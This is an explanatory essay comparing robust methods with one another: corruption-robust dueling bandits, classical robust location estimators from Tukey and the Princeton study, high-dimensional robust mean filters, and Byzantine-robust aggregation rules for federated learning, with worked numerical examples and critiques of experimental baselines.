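For contextual dueling bandits, too, no earlier algorithm had a guarantee comparable to RCDB's. But in the simulation by Di and colleagues, the context never changed and the same 32 options were available in every round, so algorithms for a fixed, finite set of options could have run on it without extension. Their table of related work lists two robust algorithms of this kind, WIWR by Agarwal and colleagues (2021) and Versatile-DB by Saha and Gaillard (2022).

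The bounds in that table roughly indicate which would have been a serious rival. They depend on the gaps Δᵢ, where Δᵢ is the probability that the best option beats option i, minus ½. If the five entries of θ* are equal in size, an option with one wrong sign has a reward 0.8 below the best and a gap of 0.19, while the option with all five signs wrong has a gap of 0.48. The sum of 1/Δᵢ over the 31 inferior options is 93.

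| Algorithm | Regret bound, without logarithms or κ | Value for d = 5, K = 32, T = 2,000, C = 45 |
|---|---|---|
| RCDB | d√T + dC | 449 |
| Versatile-DB | C + Σ 1/Δᵢ + √K | 144 |
| WIWR | K²C/Δ_min + Σ K²/Δᵢ² | about 565,000 |

WIWR's guarantee is useless here. Even if every gap were 1, which is impossible, its bound would be about 78,000 for a run of 2,000 rounds, because the factor K² multiplies everything by 1,024. WIWR might still do well in practice, but its bound gives no reason to expect it.

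Versatile-DB looks like a serious rival to RCDB. Its corruption term is C = 45, compared with RCDB's dC = 225, and its total is about a third of RCDB's. The result does not depend much on the entries being equal. If their sizes were in the ratio 1:2:3:4:5, the sum of 1/Δᵢ would be 113 instead of 93. The sum would be much larger if one entry were close to zero, because two options would then be almost equally good.

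These numbers are only a guide, because the bounds omit different constants and use different units. Research on finite sets of options usually measures regret in winning probabilities, while RCDB measures it in rewards. In the example with equal entries, converting Versatile-DB's 144 into rewards would multiply it by 8 to 17, giving roughly 1,200 to 2,400. But κ is about 0.018 in this experiment, and including it raises RCDB's bound to about 25,000. A learner who picked the worst option twice in every round would have a regret of at most 16,000. RCDB's theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a run this short, so the choice of experimental baselines matters even more.

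The two rivals' guarantees assume an adversary who acts before seeing the chosen pair, so they may not hold under the adversarial attack, which depends on the pair and its label. The greedy and random attacks avoid this problem because they do not depend on the learner's choices. Comparing RCDB with Versatile-DB under those two attacks, in the setting Versatile-DB was designed for, would have shown whether RCDB performs worse on simple problems in return for handling context. The lower bound proved by Di and colleagues does not settle this, because it concerns the hardest problems with d features, and a fixed set of 32 options may be easier.

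### A simple robust baseline

A researcher could have made a robust baseline without implementing another group's algorithm by widening MaxPairUCB's confidence radius in proportion to C. The ordinary radius allows only for random noise in honest labels. An attack may move the estimate further from the truth than this radius, so the learner may stop trying the best option. A wider radius makes the learner explore for longer before it relies on its estimate.

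The analysis of RCDB shows how much to widen it. RCDB's radius contains the term αC because each flip can shift the estimate by at most α. Without weights, a flip can shift the estimate by as much as the comparison's full uncertainty, so adding C times the largest possible uncertainty to the radius is always enough. This crude protection leads to a regret bound of order d√T + C√(dT), which is about 4,700 for the experiment's values if we count the largest uncertainty as 1 and again leave out κ and the logarithms.

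A sharper calculation gives a much tighter bound, because the comparisons with flipped labels also enter the matrix V, which limits their combined effect on the estimate to order √C instead of C. It is therefore enough to widen the radius in proportion to √C. The bound becomes d√T + √(dCT), or 224 + 671 = 895, compared with RCDB's 449. At this scale, a one-line change to an ordinary algorithm would give a bound only about twice as large as RCDB's.

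RCDB's advantage over this baseline grows with the number of rounds. With two million rounds and C again equal to √T, the baseline's bound would be about nine times RCDB's. The weights therefore improve the theoretical bound, but the improvement might barely show in a run of 2,000 rounds. Bounds can also be a poor guide to practical performance, because a learner with a very wide radius may spend most of a short run exploring.

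Di and colleagues may in effect have run this baseline already. They tuned MaxPairUCB's parameters for each attack, and the 2023 paper tuned the confidence radius of every algorithm it tested. If they also tuned the radius for RCDB's baselines and tried large enough values, then RCDB beat a version of MaxPairUCB whose radius was widened wherever that helped, which would make the experiment considerably more convincing. But the RCDB paper does not list the parameters they tuned or the values they tried, so readers cannot tell whether RCDB beat a simple robust method or only an ordinary one.

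### RCDB as a baseline

RCDB soon became a baseline itself. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) presents RCDP-UCB, an algorithm for a harder version of the problem. An adversary can still flip labels, but labels can also arrive late. Some features, called post-serving features, become visible only after the learner has chosen. In food delivery, for example, the restaurant type is known beforehand, but the food's temperature is not. RCDP-UCB trains a small neural network to predict these post-serving features.

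RCDP-UCB uses the same weighting formula as RCDB but sets α = √d/(C + D), where D measures the delay. It treats missing labels much like false ones, as something that could move the estimate by a limited amount. Its regret bound is of order d(√T + C + D) when the post-serving features are easy enough to predict.

Oh compared RCDP-UCB with RCDB, MaxInP, CoLSTIM and MaxPairUCB, and it generally had the lowest regret. Including RCDB is a clear improvement on a comparison with ordinary algorithms alone. But every reported test has delays, and RCDB was designed only for flipped labels. In runs of 2,000 rounds, the mildest delays either have a mean of 60 rounds or total 3,600 rounds, distributed by an adversary. The tests support the claim that RCDP-UCB copes better with flipped and delayed labels together, but they do not show whether it copes better with flipped labels alone.

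In one test, RCDP-UCB learns to predict the post-serving features while the baselines use only the features available beforehand, so a win there mostly reflects the value of extra information. Oh acknowledges this difference and also reports a test in which all the algorithms learn to predict the post-serving features. RCDP-UCB had the lowest regret in that test too, which is much better evidence for its robustness.

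In a further test without post-serving features, either the new weights or the way each algorithm chooses pairs could explain the difference in regret, though Oh presents the test as isolating the effect of the weights. RCDB picks both options together by maximising their combined estimated reward plus a bonus. RCDP-UCB first picks the option with the highest estimated reward and then its toughest competitor, much as CoLSTIM does. An ablation would keep RCDP-UCB's way of choosing pairs and set its weights to 1, or calculate them from C alone, but none of the reported tests does this.

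How well RCDB could do also depends on its error budget, the number used in place of C to set its threshold. The main experiments have C = 25 and D = 100, a total of 125. With ten features, a budget of 25 gives α = 0.126 and a budget of 125 gives α = 0.025. With a budget of 25, each uncertain comparison would have five times as much influence in RCDB as in RCDP-UCB, and RCDB would make no allowance for delays. With a budget of 125, both algorithms would use the same threshold, so the difference in regret would have to come from something else, such as the choice of pairs.

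The paper does not make clear which budget Oh used for RCDB. Oh gives the total of 125 and then starts to explain how α was set "for both RCDP-UCB and RCDB", but the sentence is incomplete. The wording suggests that RCDB also had a budget of 125. But elsewhere Oh describes the combined budget as the feature that distinguishes RCDP-UCB from RCDB, which suggests 25. The appendix lists the regularisation, network size and learning rate, but no value of α for either algorithm.

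## What happens when robust estimators are compared with one another?

RCDB's wins over non-robust algorithms do not show how it ranks among robust ones. Statisticians were in a similar position in the 1960s. They knew that a few bad readings could spoil the mean, and they had dozens of candidates to replace it. They have since compared robust estimators on simulated data, historical measurements and data with hundreds of dimensions. The differences between good estimators are often modest for a single column of numbers but can be enormous in high dimensions.

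### Tukey's mixture

Much of this work goes back to a 1960 paper by John Tukey, which introduced the mixture mentioned earlier, where some readings come from a normal distribution three times as wide as the rest. Hampel recounts that Tukey varied the share of wide readings from 0 to 10%. Most of these are hard to spot, since about two thirds lie within three of the narrower distribution's standard deviations from the centre. They are equally likely to be too low or too high, so they make the usual estimates more variable without biasing them.

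In large samples, the variance of the mean is the variance of a single reading divided by n. If 10% of the readings are wide, a single reading has variance 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. The median's variance is still 1/(4nf²), but the density f at the centre is now 0.372. The table gives n times the variance of each estimator, including a trimmed mean that drops 6% of the readings from each end.

| Share of wide readings | Mean | Median | 6% trimmed mean |
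|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.57 | 1.03 |
| 1% | 1.08 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 10% | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.31 |

The best possible value in the last row is about 1.26, so the mean is 70% efficient and the trimmed mean 96%. Hampel reports that the trimmed mean's efficiency stays above about 95% from 0 to 10%. At 10%, the median and the mean tie on the exact figures, although Hampel puts the median ahead.

When 10% of readings are wide, the mean and the median have about the same variance, so an experimenter who compared only those two would conclude that robustness gained nothing. The trimmed mean, which is just as simple, has a variance 27% lower than either. It beats the mean even when only one reading in a hundred is wide, and when none are, its variance is only about 3% higher than the mean's.

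On clean normal data, the standard deviation is the best measure of spread, and the mean deviation (the average distance of the readings from their mean) is only 88% as efficient. *John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003) describes Tukey's finding that a small share of wide readings reverses this order. Tukey put the share at 1.8%, and Peter Huber later corrected it to 0.18%, or about two readings in a thousand. *A (Not So) Quick and Dirty Look at Robust M-Estimation* (Wu, 1984) gives a formula from Huber's work, which implies that the mean deviation is about twice as efficient as the standard deviation when 5% of the readings are wide.

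The mean deviation is not a robust estimator, because an adversary can make it arbitrarily large with a single extreme reading. A method can therefore beat the standard one by a factor of two on contaminated data without being robust. Hampel points out that there are even better estimators than the mean deviation.

### The Princeton study

In the 1970–71 academic year, Tukey and five other statisticians carried out a much larger comparison, which Andrews, Hampel and colleagues (1972) published as *Robust Estimates of Location*. According to Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, they tested 68 estimators (Kafadar counts 64) in about 40 combinations of error distribution and sample size. Hampel, who also took part, says they used about 20 distributions and that most samples had 20 readings, though some had 5, 10 or 40.

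Most of these distributions came from one family, in which the program generated each reading by dividing a normal value by an independent positive value. The readings are normal if the divisor is constant, but some are huge if the divisor is sometimes close to zero. For example, dividing a standard normal value by the absolute value of another produces the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the average of many readings is no more accurate than a single reading.

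The family of distributions also made the simulations more precise. Huber recalls that random variation between simulated samples could easily exceed the differences between estimators. The experimenters knew the normal value and the divisor that produced each reading, although the estimators were given only the result. Tukey devised ways to use this information to remove much of that variation. Researchers who compare a new method only with the mean seldom need such precision, because the difference in performance is usually large. Ranking several good robust methods can require far more runs or a more careful design.

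The team calculated each estimator's variance and the percentage points of its distribution. They also examined how far a single reading could move an estimate and how many bad readings it could withstand. Hampel says they gave the mean only a minor place, for reference, "to show how bad it is".

Trimmed means, Huber estimators and the Hodges–Lehmann estimator did well. They limit how far an outlier can pull the estimate, but never ignore it completely. When there were very distant outliers, these estimators were less efficient than those whose weights fall smoothly to zero as a reading gets further away. Hampel favoured a gradual decline because it allows for readings that might or might not be errors.

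Even this study had what Huber describes as two "conspicuous omissions", estimators based on ranks and rules that reject outliers before taking the mean. Rejecting outliers was probably the most common protection in practice, so the original study could not show whether the new estimators improved on what careful analysts already did. Bickel, Hampel and Huber filled both gaps in 1972. The rejection rules did well only against distant outliers. They also differed greatly from one another, and Hampel reports that some failed rather badly.

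### Scoring by the worst case

With 68 estimators and 40 situations, almost any estimator can be the best in at least one of them. Huber says that Tukey mainly wanted to find compromise estimators that perform well over the whole range from normal to very heavy-tailed errors. One way to score such an estimator is to calculate its efficiency for each distribution and keep the lowest value. Unlike an average, this score does not let excellent results on easy data make up for very poor results on other data.

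Large-sample formulas can illustrate this with four distributions. The t₃ distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) has heavier tails than the normal but much lighter tails than the Cauchy.

| Estimator | Normal | Tukey's mixture, 10% wide | t₃ | Cauchy | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100% | 70% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Median | 64% | 70% | 81% | 81% | 64% |
| 6% trimmed mean | 97% | 96% | 87% | 27% | 27% |
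| 25% trimmed mean | 84% | 90% | 98% | 79% | 79% |

The mean comes last on this score, as expected. The order of the other three estimators depends on which distributions the experimenter includes. Without the Cauchy, the 6% trimmed mean has the highest worst-case score, at 87%. With the Cauchy, its worst-case score drops to 27%, and the 25% trimmed mean is best by a wide margin.

The Princeton group argued about which distributions to include. Huber had to persuade Tukey to include the t₃ distribution, because Tukey thought it so close to the normal that it would waste a place in the study. A few months later, a senior statistician told Huber that t₃ was too heavy-tailed to be of practical interest. Huber thought the truth was somewhere in between. Such disagreements matter when estimators are ranked by their worst-case score, because a single implausible distribution can decide the ranking.

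Kafadar describes three "corner" situations that came out of the study. The first is the normal distribution. The second is the slash distribution, a normal value divided by a random number between 0 and 1, which Tukey considered as unrealistic as the normal but in the opposite direction. In the third, called "one-wild", one reading in each sample comes from a normal distribution ten times as wide as the rest. For 20 readings, the mean then has a variance of (19 + 100)/400, or about 0.30, compared with 0.05 for an oracle that averages only the 19 sound readings. An estimator that does well in all three corners will probably do well in less extreme cases of the same kind.

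All three corners are symmetric, however, so errors on one side tend to offset errors on the other. An adversary who puts every bad reading on the same side causes a bias that doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Doing well in the corners is therefore only indirect evidence of robustness to an adversary.

According to Huber, Tukey thought that efficiencies between 90% and 100% are nearly the same for a user, and that using some robust method matters more than which one. If Tukey was right, most users only need to know how a robust estimator compares with the mean.

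This advice works well for choosing between good compromises, but not every robust estimator is a good compromise. In Hampel's results for the ten sleep readings, the median (1.30) and the 20% trimmed mean (1.33) are almost the same, but the median has a much wider 95% confidence interval (0.8 to 2.4) than the trimmed mean (0.87 to 1.79). The median's interval is nearly as wide as the mean's (0.70 to 2.46).

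### Measurements with known answers

Simulations can rank estimators only for the kinds of error that someone thought to simulate. Stigler (1977), in *Do Robust Estimators Work with Real Data?*, tested eleven estimators on old measurements of physical constants. Scientists have since determined these constants much more precisely, so Stigler could compare each estimate with a nearly exact answer. The twenty data sets came from attempts to measure the parallax of the sun in 1761, the density of the earth in 1798 and the speed of light around 1880.

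According to Simson (1993), in *Does Robust Estimation Change Conclusions From Economic Data?*, ten of the eleven estimators in the study were robust. Light trimming improved somewhat on the mean, but the mean compared favourably with many of the newer proposals, an awkward result for robust statistics.

An obvious objection is that the old instruments and methods had biases of their own, a problem that Stigler also considered. An estimator can only find the centre of the readings, which may be far from the true value. Suppose 20 measurements of the speed of light scatter with a standard deviation of 80 km/s and are all 100 km/s too high on average. If the scatter is normal, the mean's expected squared error is

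100² + 80²/20 = 10,000 + 320 = 10,320.

The median's variance is about 57% larger than the mean's, so its squared error is about 10,000 + 503 = 10,503. The two totals differ by less than 2%, because both come almost entirely from the instrument's bias.

Bias can also make a less robust estimator look better. If most readings are too high and a few outliers are too low, the outliers pull the mean towards the true value. A robust estimator largely ignores the outliers, so it ends up further from the true value. Good results for the mean on such data therefore don't show that it handles outliers well.

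Stigler's twenty data sets were not all independent tests. Five came from the 100 measurements of the speed of light that Albert Michelson made in 1879, which are listed in DASL's *Michelson*, a page in an online library of teaching data. According to *Michelson, the Master of Light, and his data*, Stigler divided the measurements into sets of 20 for convenience, although Michelson had not run the experiment that way and his conditions varied. Any bias common to the whole experiment would affect all five sets.

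Stigler's result is still useful despite the objection, because scientists want to be close to the true value, not just to the centre of their readings. If bias accounts for most of the error in typical data, better instruments will help them far more than better estimators. The results also test an assumption behind the simulations. Stigler (2010) recalled Tukey announcing in 1960 that contaminated distributions were sufficient alternatives to study, but Tukey offered them as a first exploration of non-normality, not as a full description of real data.

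Later studies suggest that the answer varies by field. Simson describes a 1982 comparison in which Rocke, Downs and Rocke applied twelve estimators to 47 data sets from analytical chemistry. Unlike Stigler, they recommended a robust estimator. They argued that only tests on many typical, current data sets from a particular field could show whether robust methods are useful there. In *An Effective Classroom Technique for Comparison of Robust Estimators* (1982), Smith and Iglewicz proposed simple experiments with known answers so that students could make comparisons like Stigler's.

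Simson's thesis compared robust regression with ordinary least squares on 90 economic data sets from 44 publications. The choice of method made little difference to forecasts but changed the results of hypothesis tests often enough to cause concern. Economists don't know the true coefficients, so a changed result does not show which method was right.

### Statisticians as a baseline

Few good analysts would take the mean of a column of numbers without looking at the numbers first. Hampel suggests that statisticians managed for so long with non-robust methods partly because they checked their data, throwing out outliers or using the median when the data were plainly not normal. The mean of unexamined data is then an unrealistic baseline, because careful analysts had already stopped using it.

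Relles and Rogers (1977), in *Statisticians Are Fairly Robust Estimators of Location*, compared several robust estimators with the realistic alternative, statisticians' own judgement. They asked statisticians to estimate the centre of simulated samples and scored their estimates alongside those of the robust estimators. The statisticians avoided the very large errors that can occur with least squares, here the ordinary mean. But Wu reports that the better M-estimators, a class that includes Huber's, still beat them.

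This result is more useful than another showing that a robust estimator beats the mean, because it suggests that a good automatic method can improve on expert judgement as well as on the careless use of a formula. The practical advantage may be even larger when nobody looks at the data. Hampel was already warning in 1973 that computers were processing more and more data without a competent statistician examining them.

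### When the choice of robust method matters more

Tukey's relaxed advice about which robust method to use becomes riskier for more complicated data. Wu gives a regression example adapted from work by Peter Rousseeuw. Thirty good points follow the line y = 2 + x with a little noise, and 20 bad points form a cluster far to the right and well below the line. Least squares gives a slope of −0.42 instead of 1. A robust M-estimator improves an initial guess step by step, and in this example its result depends on that guess. It gives a slope of −0.43 when it starts from the least-squares line and 1.00 when it starts from a highly robust estimate.

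High-dimensional data cause a related problem, because bad points can do great harm without looking unusual individually. Suppose each good point has d coordinates, all drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. The squares of the coordinates average 1, so the point lies about √d from the centre. In 500 dimensions this distance is about 22.4, and very few good points are much nearer or further away. An adversary can put 10% of the data in a tight cluster that is also 22.4 from the centre. No bad point is suspiciously distant, but together they move the mean by 0.1 × 22.4 = 2.24. In general, if a fraction ε of the data is placed this way, the error is about ε√d.

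Taking the median of each coordinate doesn't help. If the cluster is displaced equally in every coordinate, it is only one standard deviation from the centre in each. At that distance in the earlier one-dimensional example, the mean had an error of 0.10 and the median had an error of 0.14. In 500 dimensions, the median's total error is 0.14 × √500, or about 3.1, compared with 2.24 for the mean.

The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, also fails. Every data point pulls on it with equal strength, and it settles where the pulls balance. The bad points all pull in the same direction, with a combined strength of 0.1. The good points' pulls cancel at the true centre, but if the estimate moves a distance b towards the cluster, they pull it back with an average strength of about b/√d. The forces balance when

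0.9 × b/√d = 0.1, so b ≈ 0.11√d.

For 500 dimensions this is about 2.5, again slightly worse than the mean. The geometric median's error grows with the dimension even though its breakdown point is about one half.

### How filtering avoids the growth

The cluster is detectable in the data as a whole because it raises the variance in its own direction, from 1 to about 46 in the 500-dimensional example. A filter finds the direction with the largest variance (the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix), deletes the points furthest out along it, and repeats until the largest variance (the top eigenvalue) is close to 1.

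A short calculation shows why this removes the factor √d. Suppose a fraction ε of bad points survives at a distance δ from the centre. They shift the mean by about εδ and add about εδ² to the variance in their direction. If the filter stops only when the extra variance is at most a constant times ε log(1/ε), then δ can be at most of order √log(1/ε). The remaining shift is at most of order

ε√log(1/ε),

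which does not depend on d. Anderson and Phillips explain that, until about 2016, statisticians had to choose between fast methods with errors of order ε√d and accurate methods whose running time grew exponentially with d. Two papers then provided methods that were both fast and accurate. Their guarantees require far more data points than dimensions, however.

Anderson and Phillips examined what happens when this requirement fails. Their standard experiment had 500 points in 500 dimensions with 10% corruption, and they also varied each of these numbers. Besides the mean, they tested several classical alternatives:

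- the median and the trimmed mean of each coordinate;
- the geometric median;
- median-of-means, which splits the data into ten groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the averages in each coordinate;
- a simplified version of a method by Lee and Valiant, which makes an initial estimate and drops the points furthest from it.

The newer methods included the eigenvalue filter described above and QUE, which also filters but scores each point along many directions at once. LRV gives distant points less weight and repeatedly separates high-variance directions from low-variance ones. PGD adjusts the points' weights to minimise the largest variance, and ℓₚ minimisation looks for weights that keep as much of the data as possible without exceeding a variance limit.

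They also plotted the error of the sample mean of the uncorrupted data as an oracle, which is useful here because sampling error is large. The mean of 450 good points in 500 dimensions has an expected error of about √(500/450) = 1.05, so even a perfect filter would have an error of about 1.

### The missing √(d/n)

In their original form, some of the filters did far worse than the ordinary mean. The table gives average errors over five runs for normal data in 500 dimensions with a simple form of corruption.

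| Method | 500 points | 200 points |
|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Eigenvalue filter, original | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Eigenvalue filter, corrected | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| QUE, original | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| QUE, corrected | 1.04 | 1.70 |
| ℓₚ minimisation, original | 1.62 | 5.62 |
| ℓₚ minimisation, corrected | 1.17 | 1.67 |
| PGD | 1.08 | 1.68 |
| LRV | 1.14 | 1.76 |

The fault was in the rule for deciding when to stop. The original filters stop when the largest variance falls below 1 + 3τ log(1/τ), where τ is the expected fraction of bad points. For τ = 0.1 this threshold is 1.69. With plenty of data, the largest variance of clean points is close to 1, so the rule makes sense. But with n points in d dimensions, chance alone makes some direction look stretched, and the largest variance of clean data is about

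(1 + √(d/n))².

For clean data with identity covariance, the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance is about 4 when n = d = 500, and about 6.7 when n = 200 and d = 500. The filters therefore treat clean data as corrupted and keep deleting points until very few are left. QUE's error of 20.8 is close to the 22.4 expected from using a single data point as the estimate.

Anderson and Phillips replaced the threshold with (1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)², where t = 10 allows for random variation. For 500 points, the new threshold is about 6.0, which lies between the 4 expected from clean data and the 46 that a tight cluster can produce. With this change, the eigenvalue filter and QUE nearly matched the oracle.

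The original filters work when n is much larger than d. By the formula above, clean data in 500 dimensions would meet the old threshold once n reached about 5,500. Anderson and Phillips found that with enough data, the original filters abruptly began to work and performed almost identically to the corrected ones.

A researcher who tested a new method against the original QUE on 500 points could report an error 20 times smaller, even if the new method were no better than QUE with a corrected threshold. The ordinary mean would have been a much stronger baseline. A robust baseline is informative only if it works under the experiment's conditions. Running the original QUE on clean data would have revealed the problem.

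### Where the simple methods kept up

On clean normal data, most methods did about as well as the sample mean, and none noticeably beat it. The coordinate-wise median and median-of-means did slightly worse, especially in high dimensions. Coordinate-wise trimming and the simplified Lee–Valiant method became significantly worse when Anderson and Phillips raised the expected level of corruption, because both then discarded more good data.

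The corrected filters, PGD and LRV clearly did best against a tight cluster of bad points at distance √d. The coordinate-wise median, the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, the geometric median and the simplified Lee–Valiant method did considerably worse, even with a lot of data. At high corruption levels, these four seemed to do worse than the mean, as the calculations above suggest for the two medians. The results were similar for an attack that mixed conspicuous outliers with subtle ones.

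Median-of-means did surprisingly well, nearly matching the newer methods against both attacks, particularly with more data, though it got worse faster as corruption increased. This is hard to explain if the ten groups were random. At 10% corruption, each group of 50 would contain about five bad points, so the group averages and their median would shift by about as much as the overall mean. The result would make sense if the bad points were stored together and the program split the data into consecutive blocks, because the bad points would then fill about one block in ten. If so, an adversary could remove most of the advantage by spreading the bad points evenly through the data, and median-of-means would not be a serious rival to the filters.

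When an attack only deleted good points, no method beat the sample mean, and median-of-means was notably worse. Removing the most extreme 10% of points in one direction shifts the mean by about 0.2 in any dimension, while sampling error alone is about 1 for 500 points in 500 dimensions. Readers of an experiment that used only this attack would have learned almost nothing about how the newer methods differ.

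The ranking changed again on data from language models. Anderson and Phillips collected 400 sentences in which "field" meant a piece of land and 400 in which it meant an area of study. Four language models turned each use of the word into a vector of 384 to 768 numbers. The task was to estimate the average of the "land" vectors after "study" vectors had replaced part of the data.

QUE nearly matched the oracle for all four models. The simplified Lee–Valiant method, which drops distant points, was about as good on three of them, and median-of-means always clearly beat the sample mean. LRV almost never beat these three methods, and the eigenvalue filter failed badly even with its corrected threshold. Two of the simplest methods outperformed two of the more sophisticated ones, which relied more on the data being normally distributed.

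QUE needed one more change to succeed here. Anderson and Phillips made it stop once it had deleted more than twice the expected fraction of bad points. Without this rule, QUE did significantly worse than the sample mean in the tests they reported. This ablation shows that much of QUE's success on these data depended on a simple cap on deletions as well as on its elaborate scoring.

The simple methods were less reliable on other real data. QUE again did well on image vectors of cats contaminated with those of dogs, but the simplified Lee–Valiant method lost most of its advantage. Median-of-means no longer stood out on vectors for pleasant and unpleasant words from an older type of language model.

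When the good points came from a heavy-tailed t₃ distribution, the corrected filters, PGD and LRV all consistently beat the oracle, which is the mean of the uncorrupted points. The mean is inefficient for such data even without an adversary, as its 50% efficiency in the t₃ column showed. A method that beats this oracle may only be handling the natural outliers in the clean data better, so a good robust estimator applied to the uncorrupted points would be a fairer target.

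## Do new defences for federated learning beat simple robust rules?

Federated learning involves repeatedly estimating a high-dimensional mean to train a model. The training data stay with clients, such as phones or hospitals. In each round, a server sends the current model to some or all of the clients. Each one trains it further on its own data and returns an update, the difference between its new model and the one it received. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model. This standard method is called FedAvg. A single malicious client can move the average anywhere by sending a large enough update. An attacker may try to make the model worse in general (an untargeted attack) or to make it give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a small white patch on an image (a backdoor attack).

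FedAvg is the non-robust baseline. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences, but the evidence that newer ones beat simple robust rules is mixed.

### Four simple rules

Suppose an update is a single number and five clients take part. Four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, which average 1.1. The fifth is malicious and sends 10. FedAvg returns 2.88. The simple rules work as follows:

- The coordinate-wise median is just the middle number, 1.1, since there is only one coordinate.
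- The trimmed mean, also taken coordinate by coordinate, drops 0.8 and 10 and averages the rest to get 1.2.
- Krum selects one client's whole update. With n clients, of which f may be malicious, it adds up each update's distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the update with the smallest total. Here each update has two such neighbours. The totals are 0.3 for the update of 1.0, 0.4 for 1.1 and 17.4 for the malicious one, so Krum returns 1.0.
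- Norm clipping shrinks any update longer than a set limit to that limit, then averages them all. With a limit of 2, the 10 becomes a 2 and the average is 1.28.

| Rule | Attacker sends 2 | Attacker sends 10 | Attacker sends 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 1.28 | 2.88 | 201 |
| Median | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Norm clipping | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

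The number the attacker sends determines how far a robust rule beats FedAvg, as with the ten sleep readings. A careful attacker stays close to the honest updates, where robust rules help less. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for testing these rules, gives an example in which three honest clients send 1, 4 and 7 in one coordinate. The attacker reverses the sign of their average, 4, and sends −4. The ordinary mean of all four values is 2 and the trimmed mean is 2.5, so trimming reduces the error only from 2 to 1.5.

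### What papers on new defences have tested

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, surveyed 50 papers on defences and identified six common weaknesses in their experiments.

| Weakness | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Datasets on which attacks do little harm | About 30% of papers used only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits |
| Clients with very similar data | About 50% gave every client data from the same distribution |
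| Slow training algorithms | About 40% used FedSGD, in which a client sends one gradient instead of training for longer |
| Small-scale settings | Only 24% simulated large populations of devices |
| Simplistic attacks | About 40% relied on attacks such as random noise or flipped labels |
| Overall accuracy only | Only 4% measured accuracy for individual clients |

The MNIST figure may be too high. The survey's abstract gives about 30%, but its table lists only seven papers, or 14%, that used MNIST alone.

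The table classifies each paper by its datasets, attacks, division of data among clients, training algorithm, scale and type of evaluation. It has no column for baselines, so the survey cannot show how many of the 50 defences were compared only with FedAvg, or how many beat a median or trimmed mean.

Khan and colleagues then re-evaluated three defences, usually with 20% of clients malicious. The trimmed mean looked very robust on MNIST, where a strong untargeted attack lowered accuracy by only a point or two when clients used FedAvg's longer local training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the drop in accuracy reached about 50%. Accuracy under attack also depended on how the data was divided among clients. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, accuracy under the same attack was 75% with one uneven division and 59% with another, although without an attack it was 84% and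 86%. A stronger attack reduced the 59% to 51%.

FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its past ones and removes clients whose updates differ too much from the prediction. It made no mistakes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, even after Khan and colleagues slightly altered the data. On FEMNIST, where each client holds the handwriting of a different person, it missed every malicious client. Honest updates differ more on FEMNIST, which makes malicious ones easier to hide.

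FedRecover repairs a model after an attack. The server estimates most of the remaining clients' updates from stored records, so they don't have to repeat all their work. It brought MNIST accuracy from 80% back to 91%, close to the original 92%, but fell short by 11 percentage points on FEMNIST and 19 on CIFAR-10.

The most useful baseline for FedRecover was retraining from scratch without the malicious clients. When clients computed exact updates in only 20% of the rounds, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy on FEMNIST, while retraining with the same number of exact updates reached about 80%. FedRecover also needed more storage, with about 200 gigabytes of saved updates for one slow MNIST run.

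### Adding copies to an old rule

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, argue that the answer to their title is no. ("Byzantine" clients are ones that may send anything.) Their method, FoundationFL, adds artificial updates to the real ones before the server takes a median or trimmed mean. In each round, the server

1. finds the largest and smallest value in each coordinate, which gives two extreme vectors;
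2. measures each client's distance to the nearer extreme vector;
3. picks the client for which this distance is greatest and adds many copies of its update, usually half as many as there are clients;
4. applies the median or trimmed mean to the real updates and the copies together.

A three-client example from Fang and colleagues' conference slides shows how the choice works. Client 1 sends (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3), client 2 sends (0.5, 1.5, 0.8, 0.9) and client 3 sends (1.6, 0.4, 1.2, 0.3). The largest values form the vector (1.6, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9). The smallest values match client 1's update, so its distance is 0. The distances for clients 2 and 3 are 1.17 and 1.25. Client 3's distance is the largest, so the server copies its update.

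Copying one client's update adds no new information, but it can move the median towards that client's values. With 100 clients and 50 copies, the median in each coordinate is the copied client's value if that value lies in the middle half of all the clients' values, and the nearer quartile otherwise. FoundationFL with the median is therefore equivalent to choosing one client, as Krum does, and clipping each of its values to the middle half of the group. This is arguably a new aggregation rule, even though it uses an old one.

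In one dimension, the method can make the result worse. With the five updates above and a malicious value of 10, the client furthest from both extremes is the one that sent 1.5. Two copies of its update raise the median from 1.1 to 1.5. A real model has many thousands of coordinates, and a client that is extreme in one may be ordinary in most others, so only experiments can show how the method works in practice.

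Fang and colleagues tested it on six datasets against ten other rules, with 20% of clients malicious by default. Those rules included Krum and GAS, which splits updates into pieces, scores each client and averages the updates with the best scores. Two others were FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates look alike, and FLAME, which clusters updates to find suspicious ones. The table shows each method's worst result across six untargeted attacks, as the percentage of MNIST test images it misclassified.

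| Method | No attack | Worst of six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 5% | 90% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 27% |
| Median | 5% | 23% |
| Krum | 10% | 90% |
| GAS with trimmed mean | 5% | 29% |
| GAS with median | 5% | 26% |
| FoolsGold | 9% | 37% |
| FLAME | 7% | 17% |
| FoundationFL with trimmed mean | 5% | 5% |
| FoundationFL with median | 5% | 7% |

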